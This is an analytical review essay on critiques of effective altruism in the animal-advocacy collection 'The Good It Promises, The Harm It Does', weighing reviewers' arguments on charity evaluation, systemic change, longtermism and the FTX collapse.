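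In chapter 12, Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a domestic pig who became a companion animal. That is three times what ACE expects a recommended charity to be able to absorb in a year, and it is hard to believe that any estimate of the benefit to Esther alone could justify it. A fair comparison would also count other benefits, such as any equipment the money bought that other animals could use and any people Esther's story persuaded to stop eating pigs. In chapter 14, Rachel McCrystal similarly says she would have spent tens of thousands of dollars on lifelong care for Fred the goat "in a second".

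Weltman notices that the chapters on Esther and Fred sometimes list ways in which supporting such animals is effective after all, and at other times suggest that effectiveness is the wrong thing to ask about. A funder can check whether supporting these animals is effective. But the argument against asking about effectiveness depends on the view that care is worth more than its results, and a donor who rejects that view has no reason to change her mind.

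### What the reviewers made of it

Weltman finds the same uncertainty in much of the book. Sanders, for example, does not say how effective she thinks her own work is, so a reader cannot tell whether she disputes EA's aim of doing the most good or only its estimate of how much good she does. The two chapters on cultured meat and "alternative proteins" are mainly about whether those products work, and he cannot tell whether their authors reject the principle of preferring effective methods. He thinks many of the objections are important but that the authors weaken them by barely engaging with what effective altruists have written.

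The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, a defender of EA, is much harsher. He says the book lists the harms EA has done to activists but never seriously compares them with the gains to the animals that other charities helped. He thinks this is the book one would expect if EA were doing everything right, since any funder who chooses carefully will disappoint many applicants. He also faults the reasoning of one contributor, who concludes that EA does not save animals because consumption of animal products rose while EA funders gave more than $144 million to animal causes. Chappell replies that the money may have slowed the rise. In any case, cage-free campaigns aim to improve hens' lives, not to reduce how many eggs people eat.

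The demand for a comparison is fair. His remark about disappointed applicants is less persuasive, and he partly concedes this when he says he expects that many of the authors would have written the same things even if EA's favoured charities really were worse. If so, their complaints are not evidence for either side. A charity's director has an interest in its funding whether ACE has turned it down or recommended it, so the same caution applies in both cases.

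Chappell is more generous about strategy. He praises the passage on India and expects effective altruists to welcome that sort of evidence. He also thinks the book neglects the question of when a funder should give all its money to the option it considers best and when it should spread the money. The case for spreading it may be the best argument available to the smaller groups. If ACE's estimates contain a systematic error, such as a bias towards what it can measure, backing a few charities that all score well by the same method repeats the error each time. Spreading money over different approaches would limit the damage, even if ACE could not locate the error. ACE welcomes variety among its recommended charities but does not treat it as a reason to recommend one.

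Halteman, who wrote chapter 6, replied to Chappell. Chappell had quoted him as saying that it is morally ill-advised to spend tens of millions of dollars on technological long shots while neglecting injustices that are hurting people now. Halteman pointed out that his sentence began "One might object that", and that on the surrounding pages he had discussed the interests of future people and cited writers who defend such spending. Chappell apologised and corrected his review, then removed the passage. Another reader defended part of the criticism, because Halteman goes on to support the objection for several paragraphs. Halteman replied that he was looking for a way to combine EA with grassroots work. His chapter recommends building vegan institutions in Black communities, universities and churches, partly because funders have overlooked them. Effective altruists already accept that argument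 in other cases, and they could test it with a few grants.

Pettigrew agrees with Sanders and de Lima that people in a community often know things about it that a charity needs to know. He rejects the stronger claim, which he finds in parts of the book, that this knowledge reduces the need for the usual evidence of effectiveness. Societies are so complicated that even the people a problem harms may not see its cause or how to fix it. This seems right, and it also applies to an evaluator's staff. Local knowledge is probably most useful early on, for thinking of programmes worth testing or spotting an obvious reason why a plan will fail.

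Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, attacks the book from an abolitionist position in one of the Oxford Public Philosophy reviews. He wants to end all human use of animals and regards veganism as the least we owe them. He agrees that EA favours large corporate charities over women, people of colour and local activists, but he thinks that most of the contributors are reformists too, and that their essays are "just complaints about not getting funding". He says that the importance of choosing between reform and abolition is recognised in only one essay, which he does not name. Gruen's chapter on reform and revolution is a likely candidate.

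Francione also doubts that good advocacy needs much money. He says that if each of the world's estimated 90 million vegans persuaded one other person within a year, and the new total did the same every year after, the whole world would be vegan in about seven years. He admits that this is unlikely. His review gives no figure for how many people vegan education converts or how many stay vegan, so he has not shown that it works better than the campaigns he dismisses.

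### New money and the argument in 2026

The argument over diet change and welfare reform has sharpened since the book appeared. FarmKind, which raises money for farmed animal charities, ran a January media campaign that upset people working on Veganuary, the yearly effort to get people to try a vegan diet. FarmKind's leaders apologised in *Reflections on FarmKind's January media campaign* and accepted that they might have demoralised people who work on diet change.

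In September 2026 campaigners published Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), an open letter to the AI industry and the EA community. The letter quotes Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, as saying that newly rich people in AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals. Its expert signatories include John Sanbonmatsu, who wrote chapter 15 of the 2023 book. Anita Krajnc, co-founder of the Plant Based Treaty, leads the initiative. Laddi (2026) quotes its demand in the notes to an interview with her on the podcast *A Fork in the Road*: that this money move from welfare reforms to plant-based programmes, which would bring "multiplier benefits for animals, climate, health, food security, and reduced pandemic risk".

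Effective altruists can assess this argument because it is about effectiveness. Helping in five ways is an advantage only if the programmes change enough diets for the money, and a cheap campaign that reliably helps hens could do more good. Laddi, who signed the letter, says there is evidence that cage-free campaigns "are not helping anyone". That contradicts ACE's review of the evidence, and the chapter on India does not support such a broad claim. ACE also considers diet change. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charities* includes a Brazilian vegetarian society, and a Danish one was among the six groups under evaluation in 2026.

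*EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, a post on the EA Forum, asked whether any other justice movement had ignored the fact that it was one. Alistair Currie replied that it could be the most important post about animals ever to appear there. In his view, EA has pushed advocates so far towards welfare reform that the animal liberation movement is afraid "to say its own name". Nick Laing, who works on human poverty, also liked the post but saw less conflict between justice and EA. He wrote that a thirst for justice keeps him going, and that EA helps him act on it by finding cost-effective ways to fix the problem.

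Laing's answer may satisfy people who feel that EA is indifferent to justice, but it doesn't settle which programmes should get the money. That depends partly on whether better welfare brings the end of animal farming closer or makes people more comfortable with animal farming. Laddi and Krajnc discussed an article by Aiden Kankyoku whose title, "There Is a Path to Meat Without Misery", suggests a quite different goal from theirs. ACE's confidence in corporate campaigns rests mostly on short-term evidence, which cannot show whether people who buy cage-free eggs today will be more or less willing in twenty years to give up eggs.

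## Injustice, systemic change and longtermism

### "The Change We Need"

Gruen's own chapter is about the difference between reform and revolution. A reform improves conditions within an existing system, while a revolution replaces the system. A cage-free campaign, for example, is a reform because it gets hens out of cages but leaves the egg industry in business. According to Weltman, Gruen argues that EA pursues reform when it should pursue revolution.

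Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* connects the distinction to a quarrel among German socialists around 1900, when Rosa Luxemburg accused the reformer Eduard Bernstein of abandoning revolution. EA's opponents similarly say that the present social system causes much of the suffering EA tries to relieve, and that EA only makes improvements within the system, which prolong it. Antonin Broi discussed EA in these terms in 2019, and Pettigrew says Gruen adopts the framing in her chapter, which he calls excellent. The claim that reforms prolong the system matters most, because a donor who thinks factory farming is deeply unjust can still pay for reforms that don't help sustain it.

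Gruen also cites MacAskill's remark that the EA community was unlikely, in the foreseeable future, to focus on rectifying an injustice if its members believed that some other action would do more good overall. She says that this remark "clearly identifies EA's inability to acknowledge injustice as bad" (p. 255). Chappell quotes the passage in his review of the book and replies sarcastically that if injustice does not get absolute priority, it must not be bad at all.

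Chappell is right that Gruen's conclusion does not follow. Giving injustice absolute priority would mean correcting the smallest injustice before preventing any amount of other suffering, which hardly anyone accepts. A doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken leg does not deny that the leg hurts. MacAskill was also making a prediction about a group of people, limited to cases where they already think that leaving the injustice alone would do more good.

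A better test is a case where two actions do equal good but only one corrects an injustice. Suppose an employer has stolen wages from a thousand families. A charity could raise their incomes by the same amount by giving them cash or by winning the wages back in court. Someone who thinks injustice is bad in itself will prefer the second, while a utilitarian will be indifferent unless winning in court has further effects, such as deterring other employers. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) takes EA's goal to be promoting well-being and says this may distinguish it from a so far hypothetical movement for "Effective Justice". So Gruen could say that EA, as a project, treats injustice as bad only because of the suffering it causes. This complaint is narrower than the one on page 255, but Chappell's sarcasm does not answer it.

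She could also argue that people owe more to the victims of an injustice than to others in equal need, at least if they took part in the injustice or profited from it. Chappell considers a related view that Americans should protect each other from racism before protecting Nigerians from malaria, even if the malaria work would help more. He suggests, as a compromise, that people meet such special obligations first and then pursue EA, provided the obligations are limited. He adds that others may think it indecent, or even unjust, to neglect the greater plight of the global poor.

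The compromise works for a donor with a few local duties, but it fits Gruen's view less well. *Entangled Empathy* extends our responsibilities to cocoa pickers, garment workers and orangutans, and obligations on that scale could use up everything a donor has.

### The institutional critique

Gruen's chapter belongs to a wider objection known as the institutional critique, which holds that EA relieves harms one by one while leaving in place, or strengthening, the institutions that cause them. In her 2021 version, Crary looked at the nine animal organisations to which ACE had given its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight worked mainly on better welfare within industrial farming. ACE explained that it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare work than of the long-term effects of trying to change the system.

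Crary thinks this approach ignores why factory farms exist. She regards them as a capitalist phenomenon that one can understand only by looking at how meat companies protect and increase their profits. A donor who looks only at the hens' living conditions will also miss the harm to people. The farms pollute the air and water of people who are already disadvantaged, and their heavy use of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread. Slaughterhouses violate the rights of their workers, many of whom, in the United States, are Latin American immigrants or African-American men.

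The 2019 ratings show a preference for reform, but they also show how hard it is to say what counts as changing the system. Crary lists the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, as one of the two groups focused more on structural change. Yet two chapters of the 2023 book attack cultured meat and "alternative proteins" and, according to Weltman, criticise the Good Food Institute specifically.

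In 2018 the philosopher Brian Berkey replied to the institutional critique, arguing that no version of it is both plausible and incompatible with EA. EA already accepts that donors should support institutional change when it would do more good than the alternatives. Critics may instead mean that donors should support it even when it would do less good, which conflicts with EA, but Berkey finds that view implausible. Sebo and Singer took a similar position in their entry on activism, saying that effective altruists should learn from history and social theory how movements bring about change.

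Chappell argues that if the critics' total evidence supports the view that working for systemic change is a better bet than safer alternatives, effective altruists should support that work by their own principles. Otherwise, he argues, the critics have no basis for recommending it themselves. He adds that the evidence need not come from randomised trials. Someone who believes that civil rights activism has vastly improved society could use that history to argue for similar activism today, though any estimate of its benefits would be very uncertain.

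This seems to me correct about EA's principles but much less informative about its practice. An organisation can accept in principle that systemic change might do the most good and still rarely fund it, because it trusts kinds of evidence that such work seldom produces. Chappell fully expects large EA funders to pay for systemic change if someone shows them compelling evidence, but that depends on what they find compelling. *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a forum post introducing an academic article called "Charity vs Revolution", similarly presents the objection as partly about knowledge. An objection of this kind doesn't challenge the aim of doing the most good, but it could change where a lot of money goes.

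Crary does not want EA to absorb her criticism so easily. She combines the institutional critique with her attack on the detached standpoint. Movements for social change try to alter the norms by which a society lives, and she thinks nobody can understand those norms without making moral judgements. Someone who recognises a working arrangement as exploitation, for example, has already judged it. She also follows the philosopher Philippa Foot in treating benevolence as one aim within morality rather than the standard for all of it. Sometimes it is right to give people what they are owed even though this does not promote well-being, and Crary denies that the result is then morally worse. If she is right, the phrase "the most good" has no clear meaning, and better data would not give it one.

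However, Crary also says that EA's welfare reforms can reduce many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of industrial farming. They might instead help to perpetuate it. Anyone deciding whether to support a reform will want to know which is more likely. That is a question about cause and effect, even if understanding the situation takes moral sensibility. Crary recommends efforts informed by an understanding of the economic forces behind factory farming, because only these could be "more than accidentally effective". It is hard to see how she can say this if judging such efforts by their effects is confused.

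The three editors have the same difficulty in their joint introduction, where they write that EA supports some of the social structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining" its efforts to do the most good. Chappell objects to "thereby". Even democracy probably causes some suffering, and a flawed structure may be too costly or risky to replace. The editors would need to show that a particular reform strengthens a harmful structure enough to outweigh the good the reform does. The chapter on cage-free eggs in India at least describes how this could happen.

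The editors also say that liberation movements start by listening to the oppressed, and that EA doesn't. Pettigrew thinks they have a point, because effective altruists put much more work into measuring years of healthy life than into asking people what they want, so their help can be paternalistic. But he points out that GiveWell long championed GiveDirectly, which gives money to very poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda and lets them spend it as they like. He also sees a problem for animal advocates, who want abolition. Workers on factory farms probably want better conditions but may not want the farms to close, so listening to them could lead to reform instead.

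### The longtermist calculation

Many effective altruists now give priority to people who do not yet exist. According to Crary, weaker versions of longtermism treat threats to humanity's survival as one moral priority among others, while stronger versions treat them as the main one. The argument for longtermism uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity survives, vastly more people may live in the future than live now, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could have enormous expected value.

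Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could do as much expected good as preventing child deaths today. If it costs £4,000 to prevent a child's death, £100 prevents 0.025 deaths on average. Suppose that 10^24 people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and that spending the £100 on preventing extinction would reduce the risk by 2.5 × 10^-26, or one chance in 40 million billion billion. The expected number of future lives saved is then 10^24 × 2.5 × 10^-26 = 0.025, so the two gifts are equally good. Any larger reduction favours the work on extinction. But nobody can measure a change as small as 2.5 × 10^-26, or even be sure that a given project reduces the risk instead of increasing it.

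This argument assumes that it is good for additional happy people to exist, that benefits to different people add up, and that a very small chance counts in proportion to its size. Someone who is not a utilitarian could believe all of this and also believe in rights, promises and special duties to family. Giving future people less weight does little to weaken the argument. If each one counts for a thousandth as much as a child alive today, the required reduction in risk is a thousand times larger, but still only 2.5 × 10^-23. A critic has to reject one of the assumptions or show that the work does not reduce the risk.

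Crary attacks the longtermist assumption that an extra person makes the world better if that person's life is good enough. Many philosophers think instead that what matters is how well people's lives go, not how many people there are. Crary thinks the whole debate is empty because it concerns an abstract question that nobody can answer from outside all relationships and histories. Her argument therefore depends on rejecting the detached standpoint, as does her general case against EA.

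Gruen could give a more specific answer. Her theory bases concern for others on our relationships with them, and we have no relationship with people who may or may not exist in a million years. Someone who accepts her theory would therefore have a reason to reject the calculation without disputing the numbers. This would not justify indifference to the next few generations, whose climate we are already changing. But if extinction is bad partly because all those people would never live, her theory seems unable to account for that.

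### The editors on longtermism and FTX

The editors' coda, "Future-Oriented Effective Altruism: What's Wrong with Longtermism?", discusses, among other subjects, the place of animals in longtermist thinking. Crary elsewhere calls this "particularly objectionable" and refers readers to the coda. The complaint has some force against calculations like the one above, which count only people, but less against longtermism as Pettigrew describes it, because he includes future animals among those who matter.

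Weltman says the coda treats longtermism "in very broad terms". He considers longtermism the most philosophically complicated part of EA and the most objectionable in practice, yet outside the coda only chapters 6 and 15 discuss it. Chappell is harsher, finding no substantive engagement with longtermist ideas in the coda. A few pages could reasonably explain why the editors distrust longtermism, but an effective altruist would want to know which of its assumptions they reject.

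In December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt, the editors published *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism* on the blog of Oxford University Press. They wrote that a series of "catastrophic financial hustles" in cryptocurrency had started to expose EA's dangers. But the essay's main examples came from the book: community groups that provide vegan food, sanctuaries for farmed animals, and organisations that expand into new countries and sideline local groups. They also argued that EA's methods cannot address "historically sedimented structural injustices and intergenerational injuries" because its metrics cannot quantify them.

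Chappell replies that effective altruists are willing to estimate the value of humanity's entire future. He asks why, if they can estimate the harm of extinction, they could not estimate the harms of racism. This is a good reply to the claim that EA can only deal with what is easy to count. The editors could say that both estimates are worthless, and their other arguments suggest that they would. But they would then have no reason to expect EA to overlook injustice in particular, since it would be equally unable to judge the value of preventing extinction.

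FTX's collapse is evidence about how EA leaders chose their allies, but not about whether the longtermist calculation is correct. Crary recognises this in her 2023 article, where she calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow". She is more concerned about where the money came from and what it paid for. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Crary argues that longtermism attracts rich donors because it does not challenge the economic system that made them rich. A movement that relies on such donors has a motive to avoid the subject. That is a reason to check whether it has considered systemic change fairly, though it does not make the movement's conclusions false.

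Climate change is Crary's main example of what goes wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that 13 degrees of warming would be a global calamity of unprecedented scale, but not an existential catastrophe. Crary objects that this ranking makes the deaths of huge numbers of people seem relatively unimportant as long as humanity eventually recovers. She adds that climate change is already harming the victims of past injustice most. A calculation supports her worry about the ranking. If 10^24 future lives are at stake, saving all eight billion people alive today from a disaster that humanity would survive is worth no more than reducing the risk of extinction by 8 × 10^-15. A longtermist can avoid this conclusion by treating the far future as one priority among several, but must then explain what limits that priority.

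Singer rejects longtermism too. Crary reports that he doubts we live at a uniquely important moment in history, and that he thinks helping people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to improve the future. She welcomes his doubts but not his solution, because she thinks EA cannot recognise unjust institutions.

In chapter 6, Halteman says a reasonable person could be forgiven for thinking it too costly to spend millions on "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years". He calls such spending a long shot, but adds that the same person might still want to put some resources into it.

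### Revolution and longtermism as long shots

Effective altruists often say that they are in no position to change the social system. Pettigrew replies that, by their own standards, trying is justified if its expected value is higher than that of the alternatives, even if success is uncertain. Longtermists already reason this way when they support work that makes a good future very slightly more likely, and revolutionaries recommend the same kind of gamble. Pettigrew is not defending longtermism here. He kept donating to charities recommended by GiveWell because he disagreed with EA's turn towards the far future.

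One objection is that revolutions can go terribly wrong, especially for people who are already badly off. Pettigrew answers that a very long future could also be terrible, so preventing extinction is a gamble too. He doubts that the evidence fixes one correct probability for each outcome, and thinks reformers and revolutionaries can both be rational in the probabilities they assign. If so, effective altruists who fund long-shot efforts to prevent extinction need some further reason to refuse to fund long-shot efforts at social change.

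They might say that more is at stake in extinction. But a better social system that lasted would also benefit everyone who later lived under it, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. They might say instead that revolutions have often gone badly. This seems to me the better reason, though it applies more to violent seizures of power than to movements like the civil rights movement. Institutions can also change a great deal without a revolution, so there are many options between a cage-free pledge and the end of capitalism.

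If Gruen and her co-editors support revolution because a small chance of a much better society is worth taking, they cannot dismiss longtermism merely because it bets on small chances. They would have to show that their chances are better or that their goal is more worthwhile. Srinivasan, who later wrote the book's foreword, asked in 2015 how anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since it would mean putting a value on an unrecognisably different world. Chappell answers that a person needs at least a rough idea of the consequences to have good reason to become a revolutionary. The editors could reply that people should resist injustice whether or not they are likely to succeed. Then they would not need to compare their chances with longtermism's, but they would not have shown that EA fails to do the most good.

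Pettigrew thinks both sides could get better evidence. Before effective altruists calculate expected values, they have to list the ways the world might go, and he says they mainly discuss futures that come from science fiction or from a few prominent or loud people. Liberation movements have thought hard about other ways to organise society, and some have built small versions of them, such as socialist communes. These exist inside the present system, so they provide only limited evidence about what would happen if everyone lived that way. A farmed animal sanctuary might count as a similar small experiment, since people there live with pigs and hens without using them for food. It could show what living this way requires, but not how to persuade everyone else to stop farming animals.
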